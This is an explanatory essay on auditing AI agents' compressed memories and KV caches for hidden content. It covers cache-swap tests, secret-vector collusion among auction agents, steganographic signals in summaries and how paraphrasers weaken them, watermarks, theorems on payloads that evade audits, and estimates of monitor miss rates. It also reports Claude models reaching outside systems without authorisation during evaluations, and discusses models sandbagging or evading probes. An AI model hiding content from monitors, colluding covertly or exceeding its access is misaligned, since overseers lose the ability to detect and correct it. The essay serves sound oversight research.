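*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, August 2026) reports a large test of this kind on LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one model work in sequence and each passes its KV cache to the next. The system's developers attribute its higher scores to the "latent thoughts" in those caches. If they are right, a model that receives a cache from a different problem should score lower.

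Cheng and colleagues shuffled the caches within each batch so that no problem kept its own. The receivers got exactly the same set of caches as before, so a difference in accuracy could not come from unfamiliar inputs. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $C_i$ the cache that belongs to problem $i$, and $C_{\pi(i)}$ the one it receives after shuffling. The value of having the right cache is

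$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid C_i] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid C_{\pi(i)}].$$

They also tried caches of zeros, and random caches with the same mean and spread as the real ones at each layer.

A value of $\tau$ near zero could mean that the cache contains nothing useful, or that the receiver does not need it. The team therefore began with questions that the receiver could not answer alone. The sender was given four invented pairs, such as a nonsense name and its nonsense "signal word". The receiver was given only one of the signal words and had to choose its owner from four names. As a further control, some senders were given irrelevant pairs in the same format. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B over 1,500 runs per condition.

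| Cache given to the receiver | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The right one | 100% |
| One made from irrelevant pairs | 24.3% |
| One from another problem | 11.1% |
| Zeros | 1.8% |

Guessing would score 25%. Receivers given another problem's cache scored lower because they used the wrong information, and about 64% of their answers matched the other problem's answer. A swap alone would therefore put the benefit of the right cache at 89 points, compared with 76 when the baseline is a cache made from irrelevant pairs. Receivers given zeros probably scored so low because they often failed to give a valid answer, which counted as wrong. The right cache also beat one made from irrelevant pairs in four other models, by 58 to 79 points. Qwen3-8B again scored 100% when the team rewrote the pairs as short paragraphs.

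The results were very different on standard benchmarks, where the receiver could see the whole problem. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with both the right caches and shuffled ones. Using 2,500 runs per condition, Cheng and colleagues tested statistically whether the difference was smaller than 2.8 points, the average gain that LatentMAS's developers had reported. All seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark passed, although one showed an advantage of 1.5 points for the right cache. Mistral-Nemo-12B, a model from another family, showed no detectable advantage, but its results varied too much to pass. Random caches reduced the Qwen3 models' accuracy to almost zero, which confirms that the receivers were processing the caches.

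A set of medical exam questions shows how zeroing can mislead. Replacing the caches with zeros cost Qwen3-8B 14.7 points, which divide into

$$\underbrace{14.7}_{\text{right cache vs zeros}} = \underbrace{0.4}_{\text{right vs shuffled}} + \underbrace{14.3}_{\text{shuffled vs zeros}}.$$

Almost all the benefit came from having a well-formed cache, no matter which question it came from. An auditor who only replaced the caches with zeros might have concluded that they held valuable medical reasoning.

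Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with invented pairs on two other systems. C2C, which translates one model's cache into another's format, scored about 23% whether it used the right caches or shuffled ones. KVComm, which passes on only some layers, scored 32% with the right caches and 23% with shuffled ones. So even when a task requires information from the memory, the reader may be unable to extract it.

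*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, which Zhang and Emu published a month earlier, reports a similar split on LatentMAS. For Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics, receiving a message raised accuracy by 15 points, and a message from another problem still raised it by 8.3. On school mathematics, accuracy fell by one point overall. Receiving any message lowered it by 6.2 points and the message's specific content raised it by 5.2, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have missed both effects. The samples were much smaller, however. The competition result comes from 60 problems, and the 95% interval for the value of specific content runs from 0.4 to 12.5 points.

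### Delivering, replacing or blocking a suspect message

Accuracy is the wrong measure if the auditor fears that a message will lead an agent to do something harmful. *Beyond the Transcript*, also from August 2026, introduces Verifiable Latent Alignments (VLA), a method that records each private message together with the action that follows it. It tests VLA on simulated auctions in which language models chose their bids from a list. Some bidders belonged to a cartel that tried to keep prices low, and one member could send another a vector that entered the recipient's input like a memory token.

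The experimenters searched in advance for a vector that made the lowest bid more likely and used it as the cartel's secret message. They then ran matched versions of each auction. They delivered the vector in one version, replaced it with a neutral vector from the same partner in another, and blocked it in a third while leaving the cartel's instructions in place. The third version separates the effect of the message from that of the sender's intentions. Other versions had open collusion in text, ordinary messages or no collusion. Compared with independent bidding, the secret vector increased the share of very low bids by 56 to 63 percentage points in three model families and by 17 points in the fourth.

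VLA's monitor has three layers, and a message has to exceed a threshold at each one to trigger a full alert. The lowest layer measures how far the message's coordinates lie from their usual values in neutral messages. The middle layer compares the receiver's probabilities for each possible bid $a$ with the message, $p$, and in a matched control without it, $q$:

$$S_2 = \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}_q[a] - \mathbb{E}_p[a]\big) + 5\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

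The first term is positive only if the message lowers the expected bid. The second term responds to any change in the probabilities, even if the expected bid stays the same. The top layer uses a sparse autoencoder trained on neutral messages to look for features that are rare or absent in those messages. This is mainly to help a person interpret the alert.

The full monitor distinguished collusion from normal bidding with an average AUC of 0.993 when both agents came from the same model family and 0.854 when they did not. These figures count open collusion in text as well as secret vectors. In a further test with up to 100 bidders, only secret vectors counted as collusion. Comparing bids with and without the message gave an AUC of 1.0 in every setting, while scoring how unusual the vector looked gave only 0.5 to 0.67. The comparison was far more informative, but each setting involved only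 two auction items and a handful of message pairs.

The experiment was easier than a real audit. The experimenters planted the code themselves, told the receiver that a private message would follow, and asked it to infer the strategic intent. They also knew to look for low bids and had a matched control for every suspect message. Rerunning the suspect messages under neutral conditions cut very low bids by 47 points and removed the effect completely, but full recovery was guaranteed because the same neutral reruns defined it.

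### When one agent writes to itself

Both studies tested messages between agents, but an auditor can make the same swaps with a compressed memory just before the agent resumes work. LatentMAS is a fairly close parallel to this case because its senders and receivers are copies of one model.

After compression, an agent can no longer see the original text, so it usually relies on its memory more than LatentMAS's receivers relied on their caches on the standard benchmarks. But if a coding agent reopens a file or reruns a test, swapping its memory may have little effect even when the memory holds a lot of information. The auditor should therefore include tasks in which the agent cannot look things up again.

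An ordinary swap also changes the declared content. In Cheng and colleagues' test, for instance, the invented pairs were what the cache was supposed to convey. To test for undeclared content, the auditor needs two histories that lead to the same declared content. Suppose a user approves changes within seconds in one history and after several minutes in the other, and the two summaries are word-for-word identical. The auditor can swap the cached states and leave the text unchanged. If the swap affects how carefully the agent explains its changes, the states contain something that the summary does not.

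Memory tokens without a summary are harder to test, because their declared content is the source text. The auditor can compress the same tool output after two different conversations and swap the resulting memories. The swap would reveal any traces of the earlier conversation, but it cannot isolate a conclusion the writer drew from the tool output alone, since both memories would contain it.

The neutral control in VLA doesn't transfer well either. It reruns a sender without the cartel's instructions, but an agent that hides content because of its training has no such instructions to remove. A fresh copy, given the same source text, would probably hide the same content again, and the two memories would have the same effect. Zhang and Emu's audit includes a related control in which the receiver writes its own message with the same amount of computation. For Qwen3-4B on school mathematics,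 they found no clear difference between this message and the sender's. With a single agent, such a control can show what earlier context added to a memory, but not what the model habitually puts there.

### Interpreting the results

Suppose an auditor exchanges the cached states but leaves the summary unchanged, and the agent stops running its tests. If the result is repeatable, undeclared content is affecting the agent's behaviour. The auditor still does not know whether the states record that the tests pass, that they take too long or that the user never looks at the results. Restoring the states one part at a time can show where the content is, but not what it means. Cheng and colleagues could interpret their receivers' wrong answers only because they had invented the facts in the caches.

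The auditor also has to rule out chance, since most agents choose their words partly at random. In Zhang and Emu's audit, repeating a run with the same settings and random seed reproduced the output exactly. Where an auditor can do this, they can judge the effect of a change in the memory by comparing it with unchanged runs. If the provider does not let customers fix the seed, the auditor has to compare averages over many runs.

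A negative result does not show that a memory is free of hidden content. Even with 2,500 runs per condition, Cheng and colleagues aimed to exclude only average differences of 2.8 points or more. Hidden content that changed the outcome of one task in a thousand would shift the average by at most 0.1 points, so such a test would easily miss it. An agent can also act differently and still get the same score, so the auditor should compare its actions as well as its results. And the test covers only the situations the auditor tried, so it can miss content that affects the agent only in other situations.

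### Limiting what a memory can carry

An operator who can't rule out hidden content can apply some of the same changes to every memory during normal use. This limits what the agent can carry forward, whether or not anyone has found a problem.

The operator can discard all vectors and cached states and let the agent continue from plain text alone. This removes anything the words don't convey, but it can also make the agent less accurate. With Qwen3-4B, Brito and Baquero found that agents answered 45.0% of 7,405 questions exactly when they passed on caches, and 24.4% when they passed on short written statements. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52.8% and 37.8%. On a set of 65 problems, the scores were 33.8% and 23.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The statements were very short, so a fuller summary would probably lose less accuracy. Text also saves space, since the caches for each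 of the 65 problems took up about 279 megabytes.

**Paraphrasing.** Text can still carry a code in its wording, and having another model rewrite each summary might remove it. Anwar and colleagues tested this on their loan summaries with six ways of signalling an applicant's nationality. Without paraphrasing, the trained models used each signal to make the loan decision with 100% accuracy. A paraphraser rewrote the summaries under either a mild prompt or an aggressive one with instructions to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure.

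| Signal for nationality | Accuracy after mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Ordinary or invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

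The mild version fully removed only one of the six signals. The aggressive version weakened most signals of form but didn't always remove them. Some of the signal remains even at 38% accuracy on a yes-or-no decision, because reversing every answer would give 62%. Neither version did much to signals carried by meaning, which a paraphraser that preserves meaning can't be expected to remove. The aggressive version also damaged the content of 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the signal. In one case it turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones.

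These failures also affect audits that use paraphrasing as a test. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic has checked for encoded reasoning by comparing a copy of a model fine-tuned on original reasoning with a copy fine-tuned on paraphrased reasoning. If both copies perform equally well, there may be no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrasing. If the copy trained on paraphrases performs worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged the reasoning.

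Training the paraphraser can help. Anwar and colleagues trained one on the coin-flip task, rewarding it for closing the steganographic gap without changing the Receiver's answers. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the hidden content readable to the Sentinel. But the training needed a task on which the hidden content mattered, and an auditor may not have one.

**Coarser numbers and noise.** If an operator keeps the cached states, rounding them or adding noise might destroy a faint signal, as saving CycleGAN's maps as JPEGs did. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) adds a known hidden signal to a cache, a watermark that only someone with the key can read. It reports that rounding the cache to 8 bits lowered the watermark's strength only from 0.307 to 0.296, while accuracy on school mathematics was 93.0%, compared with 92.4% without rounding. Adding noise at half the magnitude of the cached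 values reduced accuracy to zero but still left the watermark at 0.291.

The watermark is spread over every layer and position, so it may be harder to remove than a signal stored in one place. A more general problem is that storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 only halves the memory's capacity, which was originally tens of thousands of times what the summary's text needs.

**A separate compressor.** The operator can also have a trusted model write the memory, so that the agent does not choose its wording or produce its vectors. *FlashMem* (2026) points out that a separate compressor has to process the history again and maintain its own cache. With a 150,000-token context, it has to read every token again, while the agent could have reused the states it had already computed. The agent can still influence the memory through the text it gives the compressor. Training can also lead a compressor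 to store undeclared content, so the operator has to trust how it was trained as well as who runs it.

Keeping the transcript from which a memory was made lets an auditor rebuild the memory, check it against its source and repeat the agent's next steps, though it does not limit what the memory can contain. The transcript needs little storage, since 150,000 tokens take up 0.6 megabytes at about four bytes per token. The larger drawbacks are the computing time for each replay and the risk of keeping sensitive data that the operator would otherwise have deleted. An exact replay also needs the model version, the random seed and the recorded results of any tool calls, because a website or file may have changed in the meantime.

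### What a watermark can verify

Someone could also alter a memory after the agent writes it and before the agent reads it back. *KVMARK* addresses this risk for caches passed between agents. In each attention head, a secret key selects 16 of the 128 coordinates and determines whether to add or subtract a small amount at each one. A verifier with the key reverses these signs and scores how strongly the expected pattern remains. The score was at least 0.291 in all 1,500 unaltered caches, and it never exceeded 0.007 with the wrong key.

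The watermark works well against replacement. A cache from someone without the key has almost no matching pattern, and when the key also depended on the question, only 1 of 500 attempts to reuse a cache from an earlier question passed. The watermark is less useful against small alterations. Beheshti and Xu's rule accepts any cache that scores above 0.01, and all their altered caches did. One targeted attack reduced the system's accuracy from 92.4% to 1.4% but lowered the average score only from 0.307 to 0.302, less than the normal variation between caches. In a separate test, they compared scores with those of clean copies over 500 examples and could identify which layers an attacker had changed, but a verifier would not normally have a clean copy.

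A keyed checksum is stricter because it changes if anyone alters even a single bit. Brito and Baquero attached one to each cache, covering its contents, its sender and the session it belonged to. The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones.

Neither method can detect hidden content that the agent wrote itself. The agent first computes its cache, including any undeclared content, and the system then adds the watermark or checksum. The verifier correctly confirms that the memory came from this agent and that nobody replaced it. Beheshti and Xu's method can catch an agent that discards its input and invents a new cache, because the previous agent's watermark disappears. They acknowledge that it can't catch an agent that reads its input, adds harmful content and applies a valid watermark. Compressing a cache can also trigger false alarms, because *KVMARK* relies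 on each token keeping its position, so an operator would have to add the watermark after compression.

A checksum or watermark is mainly useful to an auditor for checking that the agent later uses the same memory that was tested. Without this check, someone could submit a harmless memory for testing and give the agent a different one.

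## What a clean audit leaves uncertain

An auditor might decode a memory, probe it, have a verbalizer describe it and swap it for others while the agent runs, and find no undeclared content. The memory may hold none, or these methods may all have missed it. Anwar and colleagues prove two theorems, each giving a case in which a signal contains hidden content, which they call a payload, but their own measure, the steganographic gap, is exactly zero.

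### Payloads that pass every test

In the state-omission theorem, the payload is useless until the reader has a further piece of information. Let $Y$ be a yes-or-no answer that matters to the reader, and let $W$ be a random bit unrelated to it. The writer computes

$$S = Y \oplus W,$$

encrypts $S$ with a key that only the writer and reader share, and attaches the result to an ordinary message. If the auditor runs the test without $W$, the Receiver can decrypt $S$ but learns nothing about $Y$, as with one half of the split secret in the XOR example. The Sentinel learns nothing either, so the gap is zero. Once $W$ is available, the Receiver combines it with $S$ and is right every time. The Sentinel can't decrypt $S$ and still has to guess, so the gap is 50 percentage points if the rest of the message gives no clue.

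In an agent, $W$ could be the contents of a web page that the auditor's test environment lacks. Anwar and colleagues also suggest that $W$ could be the model's awareness of whether someone is evaluating it. They conclude that an auditor should make the test conditions as close as possible to actual use.

In the finite-family theorem, an auditor has a fixed list of tasks with correct answers $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$. The writer encrypts a random bit $Y'$ into the message. This bit is unrelated to these answers and to everything else the writer has read. Knowing $Y'$ doesn't help with any task on the list, so the gap is zero on all of them. On a new task whose correct answer is $Y'$, the Receiver is always right and the Sentinel is right half the time. This construction works for any finite list.

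Both proofs assume that the Receiver and Sentinel are equally good at reading the open part of the message, and that the cipher is perfectly secret, meaning that the encrypted text reveals nothing about what it encodes. An agent's memory is unlikely to meet the second condition exactly. The standard cipher of this kind, the one-time pad, needs a new random key as long as each message, and a writer and reader that share only their weights have no supply of such keys. They could reuse a key stored in the weights, but an auditor with the weights would also have it, at least in principle.

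This matters less than it might seem, because an unencrypted payload would also leave the gap at zero on the original tests. In both proofs, the Receiver has the key and still gains nothing on the tested tasks. The proofs use encryption only to produce a gap once the auditor adds the missing information or the missing task.

A greater limitation is that the finite-family payload is a coin flip, which an agent would have little use for. An auditor fears passwords, plans or judgements about the user, and the theorem covers such content only if it is irrelevant to every task on the list. The theorem therefore shows that no finite list can prove a memory clean, but it does not show that dangerous content would pass a well-chosen list. The same reasoning applies to a set of probes, since each probe also tests for one chosen target.

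### What a longer list of tasks adds

Anwar and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. Let $\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{F})$ be the set of payloads that leave the gap at zero on every task in a list $\mathcal{F}$. If $\mathcal{F}_2$ contains all the tasks in $\mathcal{F}_1$ and perhaps some others, then

$$\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{F}_2) \subseteq \mathcal{E}(\mathcal{F}_1).$$

Adding tasks to an audit can only shrink the set of payloads that escape it, because any payload that escapes the longer list of tasks would also escape the shorter one. In Anwar and colleagues' model, a payload that escapes also can't help the Receiver with any listed task beyond what the open part of the message already provides. They therefore recommend choosing tasks based on specific threats. If one task tests whether the agent will leak a credential, a payload that escapes doesn't help it leak one under the tested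 conditions.

The set can shrink very slowly, however. Suppose a memory's summary omits ten unrelated yes-or-no facts, each as likely to be true as false. A one-bit payload could record whether the number of true facts in some group of them is odd or even. There are 1,023 possible groups, and the answer for one reveals nothing about the answer for any other. Ten tasks that each ask for a single fact would rule out ten of these payloads and leave 1,013. A broader task covers more content but is less sensitive to each piece of it. Any of the payloads would improve performance on a task that asks for all ten facts, but only by raising the chance of a perfect guess from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512.

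The choice of question can also matter more than the number of questions. In the loan experiment described earlier, Anwar and colleagues also asked models to name the applicant's nationality. Neither the trained model nor an untrained one named it more accurately with the summary than without it, so an auditor who asked only this obvious question would have found nothing. Yet both models could use the summary's tone to predict the loan decision.

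Some tests might not require choosing a question. Anwar and colleagues suggest hiding parts of a message and asking each reader to fill them in, or giving both readers many prompts and looking for systematic differences in their answers. They have not yet developed either idea, and differences in style or ability between the readers could produce false alarms.

### Measuring the miss rate with planted test content

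The theorems show that misses are possible but not how common they are. To estimate that, auditors can plant known items in the histories that an agent compresses, mix the resulting memories with unaltered ones, and have colleagues audit them all without knowing which are which. The share of planted items they find is the audit's sensitivity, and the share of unaltered memories they flag is its false-alarm rate.

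If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of finding all $n$ planted items is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the auditors find all 200 of 200 plants, the upper bound on their miss rate is about 1.5%. If they miss five, it rises to about 5.2%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 plants with no misses.

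The calculation treats the plants as independent. If the auditors used only 20 histories, with ten plants in each, they might find or miss all ten in a history together. The 200 plants would then provide no more evidence than 20 independent ones, and the bound would be about 14%.

Anthropic's search of transcripts, rather than memories, for security incidents shows how little a perfect score can prove. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents. An AI agent had searched for the transcripts to include but missed a set containing a fourth. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four known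 incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. If the known incidents count as plants, a score of four out of four puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 53%. All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so finding them is weak evidence that the scan would catch incidents that arise in other ways.

### Choosing what to plant

A bound from planted content applies only to content like the plants. If every plant is a password in English text, a perfect score does not show that the audit can find a plan, or a password encoded in some other way by an agent. The auditors should vary what they plant, how long ago the agent saw it and how many compressions it has been through. They should include random strings, which reconstruction decoders recover especially badly. They should report the result for each kind separately, even though this makes the bounds looser. Ten kinds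 with 20 plants each give a bound of about 14% per kind.

Planting a test item in the source history is better than editing the memory directly, because the agent then encodes the item in its own way. But the agent may discard some items. If it discards 50 of 200 planted passwords, those 50 should not count as misses, because the memory doesn't contain them. Running the agent on a task that needs a planted password can confirm that the memory still holds it. Failure on the task is less conclusive, since the memory may hold the password in a form that this task doesn't bring out.

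Auditors should also search planted memories with the same effort as real ones. When Anwar and colleagues let a Sentinel reason for longer about a message that used code words, it worked out the code more often. An auditor who spends an hour on each planted memory and a minute on each real one will therefore overestimate the audit's sensitivity.

The auditors can estimate how the tools would do on unfamiliar content by leaving out one kind of planted content while they build the tools. For example, they could train probes on nine kinds, test them on the tenth, and repeat this with each kind left out in turn. The scores would probably be lower than on familiar kinds, but more relevant to an agent whose hidden content nobody has seen. However, the auditors still have to think of all ten kinds themselves.

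Conclusions are the hardest content to plant, because an auditor can control what a log contains but not what the agent infers from it. An auditor could instead train an agent to hide something and then audit that agent. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with behaviours hidden in a model's weights, and their investigator identified only 58% of them with its best tool.

Content that arises in training without anyone planning it may differ from anything an auditor trains an agent to hide. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their planted signals, which they taught using examples that followed a fixed rule. They expect signals that develop through reinforcement learning to be noisier and less sharply defined, and perhaps easier for a paraphraser to degrade. The noise could also make them harder for a probe to find.

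The form of the content can also change as training continues. Anwar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a similar loan task, in which a model first conveyed nationality through tone, which any capable model could read. After much more reinforcement learning, it switched to a private code that gave it an advantage over an untrained reader. Their own training run reached only the first stage. If auditors had tested their method on planted examples based on tone, their audit of the later model would have seemed far more reliable than it was.

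An audit that finds all 200 planted items could still find either most of the real hidden content or little of it. Suppose an audit finds 98.5% of the content that resembles its planted items and 10% of the rest. If 80% of the real content resembles the planted items, the audit finds about 81% of the real content. If only 10% does, the audit finds about 19%.

### From a clean result to a probability

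How much a clean audit should reassure anyone also depends on how likely hidden content was beforehand. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the audit, that a memory contains the kind of content the auditor is looking for. Let $s$ be the sensitivity and $f$ the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the content is there despite a clean result is

$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

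For example, suppose 500 of 10,000 memories contain hidden content. With a sensitivity of 80%, the audit misses 100 of the 500. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it correctly clears 9,025 of the other 9,500. Of the 9,125 memories with a clean result, 100 have hidden content, or about 1.1%. If the sensitivity is only 20%, the audit misses 400 of the 500, and the share of clean results with hidden content is about 4.2%, not much lower than the 5% of all memories that have it.

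These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for an agent's latent memory. The table keeps false alarms at 5% and shows how the result changes with the starting probability.

| Probability before the audit | After a clean audit, 80% sensitivity | After a clean audit, 20% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 17% | 46% |
| 95% | 80% | 94% |

The right starting probability depends on what the auditor is looking for. It might be 5% for a plan to cause harm, but that would be far too low for undeclared content of any kind in a system like MEMENTO, whose cached states contain traces of deleted reasoning by design. In such a system, a clean result probably means that the audit missed something.

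The calculation also applies to only one memory, and an agent on a long task may write a hundred. If each had an independent 1.1% chance of containing hidden content after a clean audit, the chance that at least one did would be about 67%. But memories from the same agent are probably not independent. If the agent hides something either in every memory or in none, the chance that any of the hundred contains hidden content is no higher than the chance for one.

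Sensitivity can also fall after the auditor has measured it, as it did when Westphal and colleagues trained their leaking models to evade the probes. A developer who uses audit results to decide how to train the next model may lower it unintentionally. If sensitivity falls to 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, a clean result doesn't change the probability of hidden content.

### When methods fail together

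Using several methods helps most when they miss different things. Suppose, again for illustration, that a decoder, a probe and a verbalizer each miss 30% of hidden content. If their misses are independent, all three miss

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 2.7\%.$$

If they always fail on the same content, the three together miss 30%, and two of the methods add nothing. The failures may also overlap only partly. For example, a tenth of the hidden content might be in a form that none of the methods can detect, while their misses on the rest are independent. The last column below assumes a starting probability of 5% and a combined false-alarm rate of 5% for the three methods.

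| How the methods fail | Hidden content that all three miss | Probability after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.7% | 0.15% |
| Together on a tenth of the content, otherwise independently | 11% | 0.6% |
| Always together | 30% | 1.6% |

Decoders, probes and verbalizers can all miss the same content. They may all read the same layer or the same few tokens, so none of them can find something stored elsewhere. If part of a secret is outside the memory, as in the state-omission theorem, no method that examines only the memory can recover it.

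These methods also tend to depend on the source text. An auditor scores a decoder by how well it reproduces that text, often uses the text to label a probe's training examples, and checks a verbalizer's claims against it. All three methods can therefore miss a conclusion that appears nowhere in the text. Printing it would not improve the decoder's score, the probe has no labels for it, and the auditor may dismiss the verbalizer's correct report as one of its many false claims.

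The tools often share training data and a base model as well. If the agent stores a certain kind of content in one memory out of a thousand, a few thousand training memories will give any tool only a handful of examples to learn from. And if the decoder and the verbalizer are both copies of the agent's model, both may miss anything the model has learned to ignore.

Methods that run the agent avoid some of these problems because they don't need to read the memory, but what they can detect depends on the task used. Anwar and colleagues point out that this is true of both the paraphrasing test for encoded reasoning and the steganographic gap. The paraphrasing test uses the task the model was originally solving, so it misses hidden content that doesn't affect that task. An auditor who measures the steganographic gap on the same task will miss the same content.

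Running methods in sequence creates a different kind of dependence, because later stages examine only what earlier stages pass on. In Anthropic's larger scan, a first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts to Claude for review. An incident that left no such sign would never have reached Claude. An audit that uses statistics that are quick to compute to choose which memories a verbalizer examines would have the same weakness.

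Auditors can use planted content to measure how far their methods' failures overlap, if they record which methods found each item. When three methods each miss 60 of 200 planted items, they should have about five misses in common if they fail independently, and 60 if they always fail together. Like the miss rate, the measured overlap may not hold for other kinds of content.

### Whether the remaining doubt is tolerable

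The best reason to accept some doubt is that hidden content can do harm only if it eventually changes what an agent does. Anwar and colleagues base their framework on this idea. In the classical example, prisoners hide messages in order to escape, and a guard who can't read those messages can still watch for an escape attempt. An audit based on behaviour is most sensitive to the content that matters most. It may miss content that never affects an action, but that content is harmless.

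An agent could try to defeat the audit by deliberately underperforming, but Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than in an ordinary test. An agent that ignored its memory would look suspicious. To avoid drawing attention, it would have to do about as well as the Sentinel, which is difficult because the auditor can keep the Sentinel's identity secret or use several Sentinels. They still consider underperformance an open problem, particularly since models are getting better at recognising tests. An auditor can also cause a false negative by accident if the prompts don't show everything the agent can do with its memory.

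The opposing view is that the effect may come only once, and too late. Anwar and colleagues call this the main security weakness of their framework. If the hidden content matters only in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 steps, an auditor who replays 1,000 steps has about a 10% chance of encountering that situation. A company whose agents take a million steps a day will encounter it about 100 times a day.

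That example partly supports the first view, because a company that sees a hundred incidents a day will soon notice and can stop the agents. The disagreement is about harm that can't be undone. If an agent edits a program and a person reviews the change before release, the reviewer may catch the effects of a hidden instruction, and the company can reverse the damage if they don't. If another agent can publish private data or delete the only backup, the company may notice nothing until the harm is done. A doubt of 1% may be acceptable for the first agent but not for the second, even if their audits were identical.

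Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and an outside review of it raise the same kind of doubt about whole models. Both deal with misalignment in general, where a model pursues aims its developers don't want, and not with compressed memory. The report covers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

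Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. It bases this on four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. None of them alone supports a claim stronger than "unlikely". As with audit methods, the arguments are much stronger together if they can't all be wrong for the same reason. But if the tests can't detect some form of misalignment, earlier models may have had it too without anyone noticing. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert abilities, or recognise evaluations more often, than it believes.

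METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods were sensitive enough to have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

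An auditor who can't rule out hidden content in a memory could still accept the risk if the agent couldn't do much damage with it. The auditor would need to revisit that judgement whenever the agent became more capable or gained access to more systems, even if every new audit came back clean. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can yet make such judgements reliably about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing personal views, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training has taught the models to do well on those benchmarks, and Cotra finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.
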